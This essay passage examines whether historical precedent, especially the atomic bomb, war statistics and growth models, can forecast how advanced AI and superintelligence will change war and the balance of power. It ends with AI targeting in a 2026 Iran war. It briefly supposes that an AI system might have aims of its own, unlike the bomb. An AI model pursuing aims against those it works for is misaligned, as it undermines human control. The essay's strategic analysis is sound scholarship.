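AI could automate training more easily than it could overcome resistance to change. The captains who disliked radio understood what it did, and they objected because it moved authority from them to someone else. An AGI could write a flawless plan for a headquarters run by machines and still have to wait for approval from the generals it would replace. Fear of a rival can speed up such decisions. The British navy was reluctant to make radical changes to its ships in the 1850s, but made them quickly once France had started. A government could also leave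 the old units alone and build new ones around the machines, as the Soviet Union did when it created a separate service for its nuclear missiles.

Learning how to use a new technology in war often takes experience against an enemy as well as intelligence. Watson-Watt could rule out the death ray by calculation, and a capable AI would presumably make fewer mistakes of that kind than the journalists of 1900. It could also run millions of simulated battles, but the simulations of 73 Easting were informative because they started from a detailed record of a real battle, and nobody has such a record of a war between two AGIs. Combat is not always necessary, since navies accepted steam and steel without a major war to prove their worth, but it tends to expose errors that everyone on one side shares.

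AI's effect on the balance of power would depend on who had it. If skill at organisation separated Germany from France in 1940, as Krepinevich argues, an AI that gave this skill to every army would remove one of the main reasons some have adapted faster than others. If only one state had the AI, that state might gain Germany's 1940 advantage in many areas of war at once, and its opponents might have no more time to adapt than France did.

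With AGI, Ding and Dafoe's point about industry would apply mainly to hardware. They expect an army to depend on a wide supply of engineers at home, but a state with AGI could get much of that expertise by running more copies of the AGI. In 1914, an AGI could have shown the Russian army how to encrypt its orders before Tannenberg, but the army would still have had only twenty-five telephones.

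## The atomic bomb as an earlier claimed break with history

In August 1945, many strategists decided that the atomic bomb had changed war in a day, rather than over decades as electricity had, and that most of what they knew about fighting was out of date. Their debate is the closest precedent for the present one about AI, and we can check who was right against eighty years of later events.

### Brodie and his sceptics

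According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Brodie and the Bomb*, Bernard Brodie, a Yale professor who worked on naval strategy, stopped working on sea power within days of Hiroshima and started a book on nuclear strategy. A draft by Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues, *Atomic Power and World Order*, was circulating by February 1946, and the book came out later that year as *The Absolute Weapon*. In his best-known chapter, *Implications for Military Policy* (1946), Brodie wrote that the American military had so far existed mainly to win wars, but that "from now on its chief purpose must be to avert them".

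Brodie reached this conclusion by thinking about air defence. On one day in August 1944, British defenders brought down 97 of the 101 German flying bombs heading for London. Brodie remarked that if the other four had been atomic bombs, the surviving Londoners would not have thought the record a good one. If an atomic bomb did a thousand times as much damage as a flying bomb, the defenders would have had to let through only one in 25,000, instead of one in 25, to keep London as safe as before. Total damage still depended on how many bombs got through and how much damage each one did, but the damage per bomb had risen so much that good air defence no longer protected a city.

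Brodie did not expect the bomb to bring peace by itself. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer had called it "a weapon for aggressors". In passages that Arms Control Wonk (2012) reprints, Brodie answered that it would encourage aggression if an attacker did not have to fear substantial retaliation in kind, so the first task was to guarantee that the United States could retaliate. He added that the bomb might deter attacks on great powers without preventing the political crises that lead to war. He answered people who thought humanity was now either doomed or ready for universal peace by citing "man's historically-tested resistance to dramatic changes in behavior" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2014). So Brodie thought the bomb had fundamentally changed what weapons could do, but he still used history to judge how people would respond.

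P. M. S. Blackett, a British physicist who had advised the Royal Navy on hunting submarines, thought the declaration was premature. In *Military and Political Consequences of Atomic Energy* (1948), he compared the new bomb with the Allied bombing of Germany. The Allies had dropped more than a million tons of bombs, yet German arms production kept rising until the middle of 1944. Blackett estimated that doing the same damage would have taken several hundred atomic bombs. He concluded that atomic bombs alone would not defeat a country as large as the Soviet Union, and that armies would still matter.

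American officers secretly came to much the same view. In May 1949 a committee under the Air Force general Hubert Harmon studied a planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities. It estimated that the attack would kill up to 2.7 million people and cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%, but would not by itself force a surrender or stop the Soviet army from advancing into western Europe.

Blackett's argument held for about four years. In 1952 the United States tested a hydrogen device roughly 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The area a blast flattens grows approximately with the two-thirds power of its explosive yield, so this device could flatten about 80 times as much ground. A campaign that needed 400 of the old bombs would have needed about five of the new ones. Blackett had described the bombs of 1948 more accurately than Brodie, who wrote as if they were already plentiful.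 But Brodie better anticipated where the technology was going, which is what a government planning for the 1950s needed to know. Anyone who judges military AI only by the systems now in service could repeat Blackett's mistake.

### Scenarios in place of precedent

Once the Soviet Union had the bomb too, planners had no relevant cases to study. Japan had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with in 1945, and no two nuclear powers had ever fought a nuclear war. The US Air Force turned to RAND, which it had helped set up, and RAND hired economists, mathematicians and physicists to work out what such a war might be like.

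One of their early studies was a clear success. Albert Wohlstetter and his colleagues asked where the Air Force should put its bombers. They calculated that a surprise attack could destroy most of the aircraft on overseas bases close to the Soviet Union, so they concluded that it would be safer to keep the bombers in the United States and use the overseas bases for refuelling. This lesson had no precedent in past wars, apart from a hint at Pearl Harbor. The Air Force adopted much of the plan.

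Herman Kahn, a RAND physicist, made a looser version of the method famous in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960). He borrowed the word "scenario" from film-making to describe an invented sequence of events that draws attention to causes and decisions. An analyst might start with a crisis over Berlin, fix the number of missiles on each side and the hours of warning, follow what each government could do next, and estimate the deaths. The analyst would then change one assumption to see whether the best policy changed. In one table, Kahn estimated that the economy would need one year to recover if two million Americans died, ten years if 20 million died, and a century if 160 million died. He wanted readers to see that some nuclear wars would be much worse than others, so preparation was worthwhile. That point is reasonable, but the table made his figures look like measurements when nobody could check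 them.

Many officers resented lectures on war from civilians who had never fought. Thomas White, a former Air Force chief of staff, complained in 1963 about pipe-smoking "defense intellectuals" and doubted that young professors could stand up to a real enemy. Alain Enthoven, an economist who had moved from RAND to the Pentagon, reportedly told a general that he had fought as many nuclear wars as the general had.

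Enthoven had the stronger argument, since the officers' experience came from a different kind of war and sometimes misled them. In 1960, officers drew up the first unified American nuclear war plan, which would have repeated the city bombing of 1945 on a far larger scale. It would have sent the whole force against the Soviet Union, China and eastern Europe, even if China had stayed out of the conflict.

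The analysts made their own worst mistake over the "missile gap". *Are you really in a race?*, an essay drawing on the memoirs of the RAND analyst Daniel Ellsberg, recounts how the Air Force and the CIA predicted that the Soviet Union would have several hundred intercontinental missiles by 1960 or 1961, and thousands later in the decade. That many missiles could have destroyed most American bombers on the ground. RAND staff worked through the night on the problem. Ellsberg and Enthoven, both in their twenties, did not join the generous pension scheme because they did not expect to live to collect it. In 1961 new intelligence showed that the Soviets had four such missiles, all at one site, against about forty American ones.

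The analysts had reasoned correctly from a false estimate of the Soviet missile force, and no better calculation could have corrected that estimate. Suppose American bombers stood on 50 bases and an attacker needed three missiles to be sure of destroying each one. The Soviets would then have needed 150 missiles, so a force of several hundred could have destroyed all the bases, but a force of four could not. Ellsberg saw that the analysts had also misjudged Soviet intentions. Khrushchev could have built many more missiles but chose not to, which did not fit the picture of a government bent on conquest.

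*Are you really in a race?* compares fear of a Chinese lead in AGI with two earlier American fears. Scientists who feared a German bomb pushed the United States into the Manhattan Project, a crash programme that cost 0.4% of national income in its peak year, but Hitler had decided against such a programme in June 1942. During the "bomber gap" of the mid-1950s, American estimates ran to hundreds of Soviet long-range bombers. The Soviets had 30 of the type in question in 1956, while the United States built up a fleet of more than 2,500. The essay warns that fear about AGI could produce the same waste and danger. It also notes that American officials underestimated the Soviet nuclear programme, which they had expected to take about a decade to produce a bomb. These cases are a good reason to check whether a rival is really racing before assuming either answer.

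Scenarios and models were more useful for preventing a war than for predicting one. Analysts who had spent years imagining accidents and surprise attacks could suggest precautions against them. Three books and a special issue of the journal *Daedalus*, published in 1960 and 1961, set out the theory of arms control before the superpowers signed any major nuclear agreement. *Are you really in a race?* traces all four to a joint seminar at Harvard and MIT. Many of the seminar's members later entered government and contributed to the first American–Soviet arms limitation agreement in 1972.

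Predictions about nuclear weapons did worse. In 1960 the novelist and physicist C. P. Snow said it was certain that some would go off within ten years if the arms race went on. No country has used one in war since 1945. By the 1970s Brodie himself was criticising his former colleagues for knowing too little diplomatic and military history. He complained that people trained to compare weapons had neglected the political question of what a government was fighting for, and Vietnam had made the results plain. He had not, however, returned to the view that old wars could explain nuclear ones.

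### The American monopoly

Only the United States had the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949, so that period is the obvious test of what a monopoly on superintelligence might allow. The monopoly was weaker than it sounded, because the country had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948. Each took a large team roughly two days to assemble, and only about thirty bombers could carry them.

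The bomb may have hastened Japan's surrender, although the Soviet attack on Japan in the same week makes it hard to tell how much the bomb mattered. It also let the United States send most of its soldiers home while promising to defend western Europe. But it did not get Soviet troops out of eastern Europe, stop the communist takeover of Czechoslovakia in February 1948, or prevent the blockade of West Berlin that June. The bomb may have made Stalin more careful, since Soviet forces did not shoot down the aircraft supplying the city. But he also had good reasons to avoid another war so soon after the Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people.

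Stalin did build a bomb. Two weeks after Hiroshima he set up a committee with almost unlimited resources, and the first Soviet test followed in August 1949. *Are you really in a race?* says that the Soviets caught up so fast only because of immense espionage. The historian David Holloway estimates that espionage saved them a year or two, which suggests that secrecy could have prolonged the American monopoly but not made it permanent.

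Some people did want to use the monopoly to keep the Soviet Union from getting the bomb. To do that, the United States had to know how close the Soviets were, be able to stop them without unacceptable losses, and be willing to attack. It didn't know how close they were, since the CIA in 1948 thought a Soviet bomb was most likely to come in 1953. If Harmon's committee was right, it also lacked the means to stop them. Truman disliked the weapon and told officials that it was not like other arms because it killed women and children. But the attack he turned down would probably have failed, so it is hard to tell how unwilling he was.

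The next few years are a better test of restraint. By 1953 the United States had more than a thousand bombs and the Soviet Union perhaps a tenth as many. Eisenhower asked his secretary of state that autumn whether their duty to future generations might require them to start a war at the most favourable moment. His government considered preventive war and rejected it. American leaders thus held back despite a large lead, but they also knew by then that some Soviet bombs might get through.

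This precedent is only moderately reassuring about superintelligence, because restraint was easiest when prevention meant killing millions of people. States have been more willing to act when prevention required far less force. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and the United States and Israel are widely believed to have wrecked Iranian centrifuges with the Stuxnet computer worm, discovered in 2010. If a superintelligence could quietly disable a rival's AI project, its owner's decision would be more like the decision to use Stuxnet than a decision to drop atomic bombs on 70 cities.

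A monopoly on superintelligence might also strengthen itself. Atomic bombs could not design better atomic bombs or run the factories that made them, so the American lead did not grow automatically. The Soviet Union caught up in four years, but an AI that sped up AI research might extend its owner's lead over the same length of time. But the lead might instead be very brief. *America's AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, argues that the American lead in the best models has shrunk from over a year to two or three months, and that AI has no single threshold that would give anyone a decisive advantage.

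The lack of a threshold could make the end of an AI monopoly hard to notice. A Modern War Institute essay on the nuclear analogy says that weather aircraft detected the Soviet test of 1949 by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Some senior American officials still refused to believe that the monopoly was over until they saw more evidence. There is no equivalent way to detect a new AI model, and people may argue for months about whether it is a superintelligence. The essay also notes that government scientists built the bomb in isolation, whereas private companies lead in AI and some publish their models. Another difference is that an AI system, unlike the bomb, might have aims of its own.

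The late 1940s may have stayed calm because the American atomic arsenal was still weak. Stalin could wait four years because fifty bombs would not have destroyed the Soviet Union. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that the assumptions behind an American race for superintelligence also make the race extremely dangerous. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and if states care most about survival, rivals have reason to fight before the race ends. A Chinese government that took American claims about superintelligence literally could not wait as Stalin did.

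### Did the bomb transform statecraft?

Robert Jervis, an American political scientist, gave the fullest version of Brodie's view in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). He argued that once two states can each destroy the other after absorbing an attack, neither can protect itself by winning a war, so military superiority loses most of its value. Jervis drew testable predictions from this argument. The superpowers should stay at peace with each other, serious crises should be rare, leaders should mostly respect the status quo, and the side with more weapons should not get its way more often.

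Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), asked why the superpowers behaved so much like earlier rivals despite having nuclear weapons. A few hundred warheads that could survive an attack should have been enough to deter one, but the American stockpile passed 31,000 in the 1960s and the Soviet one reached about 40,000 in the 1980s. Each side spent heavily on tracking the other's submarines and targeting the other's missiles more accurately. They also kept competing for allies and strategic territory. Lieber and Press accept that nuclear weapons are very good at deterring invasion, but they argue that mutual vulnerability is neither automatic nor permanent, so governments keep working to protect their own arsenals and threaten those of others.

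Jervis explained the arms race by saying that leaders had failed to understand their situation. Five years earlier he had written a book, *The Illogic of American Nuclear Strategy*, about planners who treated nuclear weapons like larger versions of ordinary ones. He may well have been right about the planners. But this defence of his theory turns it from an account of what states do into advice about what they should do. If leaders keep acting as though superiority matters, a historian of earlier arms races will predict their behaviour better than a theorist who knows that it doesn't.

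The absence of a war between the United States and the Soviet Union is harder for Lieber and Press to explain. The two countries were rivals for over four decades and had allies on each other's borders, yet they never fought openly. Nuclear weapons may have helped prevent a war, but so did memories of 1945 and the stable division of Europe. Nuclear-armed states have also fought each other. Soviet and Chinese troops clashed on their border in 1969, and India and Pakistan fought in Kargil in 1999, a year after both had tested nuclear weapons. In each case, though, the two governments kept the fighting small.

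A strategist who relied on continuity in 1945 would therefore have been right to expect spies, arms races, alliances and proxy wars. Political purpose and counteraction largely survived the bomb. But the same strategist would probably have expected a third world war within a few decades, and planned to win it as the Allies had won the second, by producing more tanks and aircraft than the enemy. Material limits no longer constrained war in the same way once a poor country with a few bombs could threaten a rich one. Mutual nuclear vulnerability did not exist in 1945. It emerged gradually as the Soviet arsenal grew, and became much more secure after the first American missile submarine went on patrol in 1960. People who now call it a lesson of history are relying on something that an earlier break with history produced. Fearon considers whether AGI would defeat these retaliatory forces in the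 collection by Kreps and colleagues.

### The precedent in the AI debate

In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (2026), the historian Niall Ferguson makes a case for negotiation by comparing the present with the years when only the United States had the atomic bomb. His evidence is Mythos, an Anthropic model that found security flaws in widely used software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. He reports Anthropic's estimate that others would match the model within six to eighteen months. He thinks that in the meantime Beijing may fear an American cyberattack and act first. For example, it might claim the right to collect customs duties on goods entering Taiwan, which would challenge Washington to fight over the island where most advanced chips are made.

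Ferguson doubts that the current American government has Truman's self-restraint. He wants the two powers to agree on AI arms control and to stop models as strong as Mythos from spreading, much as the non-proliferation regime of the 1960s limited the spread of nuclear weapons. *AI Is the Most Dangerous Arms Race in History* (2026), his newspaper version of the argument, calls for the kind of doctrine and arms control that stabilised the Cold War.

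Ferguson says that the Soviets would not discuss arms limits until they had caught up, which is why the main agreements came only in the 1970s. He argues that China has reason to talk now because it is behind and therefore vulnerable. But the Soviet Union was also behind and vulnerable in 1946, when the United States proposed international control of atomic energy. Stalin refused, partly because the plan would have left the Americans with knowledge that his own scientists lacked. Chinese leaders could see a limit on advanced models in the same way, unless the United States also gave up something they feared. Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, reject such agreements altogether. They start from AI's potential to greatly increase a state's power, which is also Ferguson's reason for wanting a deal.

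Ferguson is more persuasive about speed. Little more than five years passed between an explanation of nuclear fission and a bomb, while the first nuclear electricity came only in 1951. This counts against the expectation that military AI will need as long as electric power did. Still, the bomb was a single device that existing aircraft could carry. The submarines, early-warning radars and procedures that made deterrence fairly safe took another fifteen years or more.

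Hal Brands, a historian at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the Cold War is a poor guide to stability. He argued in *How the US Could Lose the AI Arms Race to China* (2025) that the country ahead in an era's main technologies tends to set that era's rules, and that the American lead was in danger. He then edited *Geopolitics of AI* (2026). Alnajar, who reviewed the book for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, quotes Brands's warning that ideas of stability from the Cold War "conceal strategic traps". Brands argues instead that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage".

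Brands is right that mutual vulnerability may be a poor model for a technology whose owners can keep improving it. But the Cold War gives little support to the idea that American advantage produces stability. The Berlin crisis of 1961 and the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 happened when the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons. Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba partly to make up for his shortage of long-range missiles. A defender of Brands could answer that Khrushchev backed down because he was weaker, but he had still taken the risk, and Kennedy later put the odds of war at between one in three and even.

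Not all the contributors to Brands's volume share his confidence in a lasting lead. Alnajar singles out Mark Leonard, who expects AI to become a commodity, "erasing any first-mover advantage". Brands accepts that first movers are "eventually overtaken", but, as Alnajar points out, he applies this to America's rivals and not to the American lead on which his account of stability depends. Ahmed and Chorev's chapter, *Strategic Autonomy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes formidable obstacles to turning a lead into dominance, including dependence on foreign resources and difficulties with adoption. In another chapter, Jacquelyn Schneider concludes from experiments and war games that fear is much less likely to cause a pre-emptive attack than anger or overconfidence, so a frightened China might be more patient than Ferguson expects.

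In TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, advocates of deterring AI projects by sabotage argue that the destabilising pursuit of nuclear monopoly gave way to stable deterrence, and that AI may follow the same course. They leave out how long the change took. Twenty-three years passed between the first Soviet test and the 1972 agreement, and the most dangerous crisis of the Cold War occurred during that time.

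Frelinger and Mueller (2026) draw a more specific lesson in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They want the United States to make its AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack, so that a rival has less to gain by launching one. Wohlstetter gave similar advice about bombers, and it was sound even though he and his colleagues overestimated the Soviet threat. Because that advice did not depend on which side was ahead, it is a safer lesson to borrow than one that does. It may be harder to apply to AI, however, because a data centre that uses as much electricity as a city cannot be moved and hidden like a submarine.

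## Statistics: war and growth over the long run

The United States and the Soviet Union never fought each other openly, and many people credit nuclear weapons. But great-power wars are rare anyway, so eighty years without a third world war might only be luck. Researchers have tried to find out whether it is by studying the dates and death tolls of earlier wars. Others have studied economic growth over a much longer period, and some of them think the past itself gives reason to expect a break from past trends.

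### Has war declined?

The psychologist Steven Pinker is the best-known advocate of the view that war has declined. In *The Decline of War and Conceptions of Human Nature* (2013), he wrote that Western European countries had started about two wars a year for six centuries but none since 1945. Worldwide, wars killed almost 300 of every 100,000 people a year during the Second World War, almost 30 during the Korean War, and fewer than one this century. He credited trade, democracy and international organisations, among other things, but accepted that it was too early to know whether the decline would last.

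Others have been too early in hoping that war was declining. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, quotes the historian Henry Buckle, who wrote in the 1850s that wars were clearly becoming less frequent, since Britain had been at peace for nearly forty years before the Crimean War.

Bear Braumoeller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, objected to Pinker's use of deaths per person because that number falls whenever the population grows faster than the death toll, even if countries are as ready to fight as ever. He preferred to compare how often countries use force with how often they have the opportunity. In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, he gave the example of Bolivia and Botswana, whose peaceful relations are not evidence of restraint because they have almost nothing to fight about. By his measure, countries were as willing to fight as before.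 Pinker's figures still show how likely a person is to die in a war, but a government also wants to know how likely a war is.

In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), the computer scientist Aaron Clauset asked whether chance alone could explain the peace. He used data on 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, each with at least 1,000 battle deaths. He tested the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson's idea that wars start at random at a constant average rate, and that their sizes follow a power law, in which the number of wars falls by the same proportion each time the death toll rises tenfold. Among the larger wars in Clauset's data, the chance that a war kills at least *x* people is proportional to *x*^−0.53, so wars at least ten times as deadly are about 30% as common.

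Wars differ enormously in size. The median war killed 7,900 people in battle, while the Second World War killed 16.6 million. Several decades can therefore pass by chance with only fairly small wars before one kills more people than all of them combined.

Clauset explained his test more fully in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019). He called a war large if it had at least 26,625 battle deaths, as a quarter of the 95 wars did. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, but only five between 1940 and 2003. He then generated artificial histories by keeping each war's date but drawing its death toll at random from the whole list. The risk of a large war does not change in 1945 in these histories, yet 62% of them contained a period at least as long and peaceful as the one after 1940. He estimated that the real peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years before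 chance became an implausible explanation by the usual 5% standard. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, he said that a model with more information, such as who was fighting and why, might shorten the wait.

The 62% covers quiet periods that begin at any date. Choosing 1945 in advance would give a stricter test. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) reports 38 wars between states since 1946 in the same data set. If each had a one-in-four chance of being large, five or fewer would be large only about 6% of the time. This figure overstates how unusual the period since then has been, because most people single out 1945 knowing what came afterwards. But Brodie was already treating the bomb as a turning point in 1946, so the choice of date is not purely hindsight.

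Researchers who search for the date of a change are more likely to conclude that a change happened. Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020), in *Statistical sightings of better angels*, modelled the full range of death tolls and concluded that 1950 was the most likely date of a change for the better. *Combining Information Across Diverse Sources* (2026) arrives at the same date using battle deaths, but also treats 1939 and 1965 as serious candidates. So even if the change was real, its date is uncertain by about 25 years.

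### Waiting for proof

Suppose great-power wars start at random, at an average of two a century. The chance of having none for *t* years is then e^(−0.02*t*). For the 81 years from 1945 to 2026 it is about 20%, so a gap this long is not very unusual. The chance falls below 5% only after 150 years, in 2095. If Korea counts as a great-power war, because American and Chinese troops fought each other there, the gap starts in 1953 and the date moves to 2103. If the old rate was only one war a century, the chance takes 300 years to fall below 5%.

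A real fall in the risk could easily fail this test. If the risk had dropped to a quarter of its old level in 1945, the chance of 150 years without a great-power war would still be only 47%. A rise in the risk would show up sooner. Two great-power wars within a decade would be strong evidence of a change, because at the old rate this would happen less than 2% of the time. But a government wants to know about the higher risk before the first of those wars. If AI made great-power wars much more or less likely, counting them would confirm it far too late to guide policy.

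A government does not have to wait for significance at the 5% level before it acts. Suppose that in 1945 it thought the risk was equally likely to have stayed the same or fallen to a quarter. After 81 peaceful years, it should think there is about a 77% chance that the risk fell. That is enough to act on, but the result depends on the starting odds, which come from a judgement about why wars happen. It also assumes that whatever kept the peace is still there. If nuclear weapons kept the peace, and AI allowed one power to disarm another, the peaceful decades would no longer be a guide to the risk.

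Smaller conflicts are more common, so they provide evidence faster. Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026) counts eight conflicts between states in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most in any year since its records began in 1946. SIPRI's *Global trends in armed conflict* counts six for the same year because it uses a different definition of conflict. Both figures are bad news, but they don't directly measure the risk of a great-power war. Most of these conflicts killed far fewer people than the war between Russia and Ukraine, in which Uppsala recorded at least 94,700 deaths in 2025.

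Whether a small conflict becomes a huge one depends a lot on escalation. Clauset, Walter and colleagues compared each year's battle deaths with the next year's in wars since 1946. Deaths sometimes rose tenfold or even a hundredfold in a year, and falls of the same size were about as common. Very large civil wars tended to die down, but wars between states remained at risk of growing. In the researchers' models, wars became as large as the real ones only when fighting could escalate. If automated forces escalated more often than people do, AI could therefore make war much more dangerous without making it more frequent, and a count of new wars would not show the change.

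### Growth that speeds up

Economic history covers a much longer period. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson fitted a model to estimates of world output over two million years. He found three modes of steady growth, based on hunting, farming and industry, each growing roughly a hundred times as fast as the one before. Output doubled about every 250,000 years under hunting, every 900 under farming and every 15 under industry.

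Each mode also multiplied output by a few hundred, or about eight doublings, before the next one took over. Eight doublings at the industrial rate take about 120 years, so if the pattern holds, a new mode could arrive fairly soon. Hanson said the record "weakly suggests" one within a century, with output doubling in days rather than years. The evidence is weak because the pattern rests on only two transitions. The early figures also depend on population estimates, since nobody measured output in prehistory.

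David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) described the same history as one continuous acceleration. In his model, a larger economy can invest more in technology, which makes it grow faster. For example, if output takes 100 years to double and each further doubling takes 71% as long as the one before, the doublings take 100 years, then 71, then 50, and so on. Infinitely many doublings would fit within about 345 years, so output would have to become infinite by then. Roodman's central projection reached infinity around the middle of this century. He took this as a sign that the system was unstable, not as a forecast, and thought collapse was possible as well as explosive growth.

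In Hanson's model, each transition is a structural break that changes the process driving growth, so an economist who knew only the farming economy could not have calculated how fast the industrial economy would grow. In Roodman's model, the same rule applies throughout but eventually produces unprecedented growth. Karnofsky's *A Note on Historical Economic Growth* treats both models as possible readings of the record. Under either one, people who expect a break also rely on history, and they look further back than their opponents do.

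Growth has already stopped accelerating once. In a comment on *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a reader notes that the economist Michael Kremer matched a million years of population growth with a similar rule, in which larger populations grow faster. The rule failed about two centuries ago, when richer families began to have fewer children. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, builds on this explanation. For most of history, more output fed more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Smaller families broke this feedback loop, and income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant rate for 150 years. AI might restore it, because an economy could turn extra output into extra digital workers.

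Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that such results depend on a knife-edge assumption about returns. Suppose AI replaces all human labour, so that output depends only on capital *K*, including the machines that run the AI, and is proportional to *K*^α. If the economy invests a fixed share of its output, capital grows at a rate proportional to *K*^(α−1). A thousandfold increase in capital then doubles the growth rate if α is 1.1, but halves it if α is 0.9, and growth keeps slowing. This is a strong objection to predictions of infinite growth, but even with α at 0.9, capital would grow a thousandfold before its growth rate halved, which would be more than enough to upset the balance of power.

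### A century in a decade

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) predicts a century of technological progress in a decade, beginning soon after AI can do almost all the thinking that research requires. It bases this on the growth of research effort, which is about 4% a year for humans. Even in its conservative scenario, where power shortages stop companies from enlarging training runs, AI research effort grows fivefold every year after it matches the human total, which would make it about ten million times as large in a decade.

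In MacAskill and Moorhouse's model, ten million times the research effort would produce less than ten million times the progress. The yearly growth rate of technology is proportional to *S*^0.75/*A*^2.4, where *S* is research effort and *A* is the level of technology. Doubling the effort speeds up progress by only about 70%, because researchers duplicate each other's work. Ideas also get harder to find, so once technology is twice as good, the same effort yields less than a fifth of the growth rate. If effort grows by 4% a year, technology's growth rate settles at 0.75 × 4/2.4, or 1.25% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that fitting a century of progress at that rate into ten years would require research effort to rise about 600 times, which their conservative scenario easily exceeds.

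The need for physical experiments could limit how much AI speeds up research. A drug trial takes months however clever its designers are, and a physicist may need a particle accelerator. MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that mathematics and computer science could advance quickly even if medicine lagged. AI could also plan experiments far more carefully and sometimes replace them with simulations.

They test the objection by giving thinking a weight of 0.7 in research and physical inputs a weight of 0.3. With the same laboratories, 10,000 times as much thinking would then count as 10,000^0.7, or about 630 times as much research, just over the 600 needed. They base the weight on labour's share of research spending, but that share comes from a world where thinking is scarce and may not apply when thinking is ten million times more abundant. If the weights were reversed, even a ten-million-fold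 increase in thinking would count as only about 126 times as much research.

In a footnote to their paper, they consider a model in which researchers quickly run out of useful tasks to do in parallel and have to wait for experiments that must happen in sequence. In that model, even ten million times the effort raises technological growth only to about 20% a year. This is slightly more than a tenfold speed-up requires, but the model leaves out the growing difficulty of finding ideas. They admit that the case for a century in a decade "no longer seems clear" on these assumptions. So the prediction depends heavily on how well thinking can replace experiments, which nobody has been able to test on anything like this scale.

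Institutions could add further delays. MacAskill and Moorhouse mention that American regulators held a key meeting on a COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out, possibly because the law required 15 days' notice. An invention matters in war once forces can use it, and armies took decades to absorb electricity. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI could speed up production too. In their example, automated factories can copy themselves in two years and devote three-quarters of their capacity to doing so, which would double their number about every two and a half years. Such factories would loosen material limits considerably, but engineers would first have to build robots that can work without human hands.

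AI researchers are divided about how soon AI would speed up technological progress. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the median respondent gave a 20% chance that progress would become dramatically faster within two years of AI outperforming people at every task, and an 80% chance within thirty years. The speed-up that METR measured at Anthropic is far smaller than a tenfold acceleration across all technology.

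### Does the risk of war follow the calendar?

If great-power wars occur at an average rate of two per century, the chance of at least one in a given decade is 18% (1 − e^−0.2). This assumes that the risk builds up over time. If it instead builds up with technological change, because new weapons and sudden shifts in power start wars, a decade containing a century's worth of change would carry a century's risk, or 86% (1 − e^−2).

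Nobody has shown whether the risk of war should be measured per year or per unit of technological change. Clauset's data seem to favour years, since wars between states kept starting at a similar rate from 1823 to 2003 while weapons, trade and the number of countries changed enormously. He calls this stability "a profound mystery". But if Davidson is right that the leading economies have grown steadily for 150 years, technology may have advanced at a fairly even pace for most of that time. The rate of war would then look stable by either measure, and only a period of much faster change could show which one is right.

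The risk of war probably depends on both calendar time and technological progress. Leaders grow old, governments lose elections and people forget the last war at much the same pace regardless of technology. But new technology can also shift power rapidly, which can lead a declining state to fight before it is too late. If a quarter of the risk depended on technological progress and the rest on calendar time, the risk of a great-power war in the accelerated decade would be 48%.

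The figure could be higher than 86%, because people would not make decisions faster as technology sped up. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the twentieth century running ten times as fast, which would have shortened the Cuban missile crisis to 31 hours. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the American deliberations, believed the group would have chosen a much riskier course if it had been forced to decide within 24 hours. But faster change could also bring protection against war sooner. Nuclear weapons may have made great-power war less likely, and so may the satellites that let each side count the other's missiles. A century of inventions in a decade might include others that do the same, but governments would have much less time to learn how to use them safely.

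## Observation: AI in the wars of Iran, Ukraine and Gaza

Wars already under way can show what AI does in battle. They provide evidence much sooner than counting great-power wars, which might take a century to show whether AI had changed the risk of one. In Iran, Ukraine and Gaza, armed forces have used AI to sort intelligence, suggest targets and steer drones. People still chose the enemies and aims and approved the targets, so these wars are evidence only about the first of the three stages, in which AI is a tool.

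### Target lists in minutes

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026 and stopped on 8 April. In Foreign Affairs' *Losing the War of the Future*, Scharre (2026), a former US Army Ranger who now works at CNAS, counts more than 13,000 American strikes over those 39 days, or about 330 a day. The pace was faster at first. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. In *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, the defence analyst John Arquilla (2026) puts the average for the opening weeks at about 500 targets a day. These target counts are not strictly comparable with Scharre's strike count, because one target can take several strikes. A later section covers James Lacey's forecast, which is based on the same strike figures.

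Some of this speed came from the Maven Smart System, software that Palantir makes for the American military. Officers call the steps from noticing a target to attacking it the kill chain, and the US Air Force lists six of them: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Fixing a target means establishing exactly where it is, and assessing means checking whether the attack worked. Traditionally, intelligence analysts and imagery specialists identify a possible target, targeteers work out how to strike it, lawyers review the plan, a commander approves it and a crew launches the weapon.

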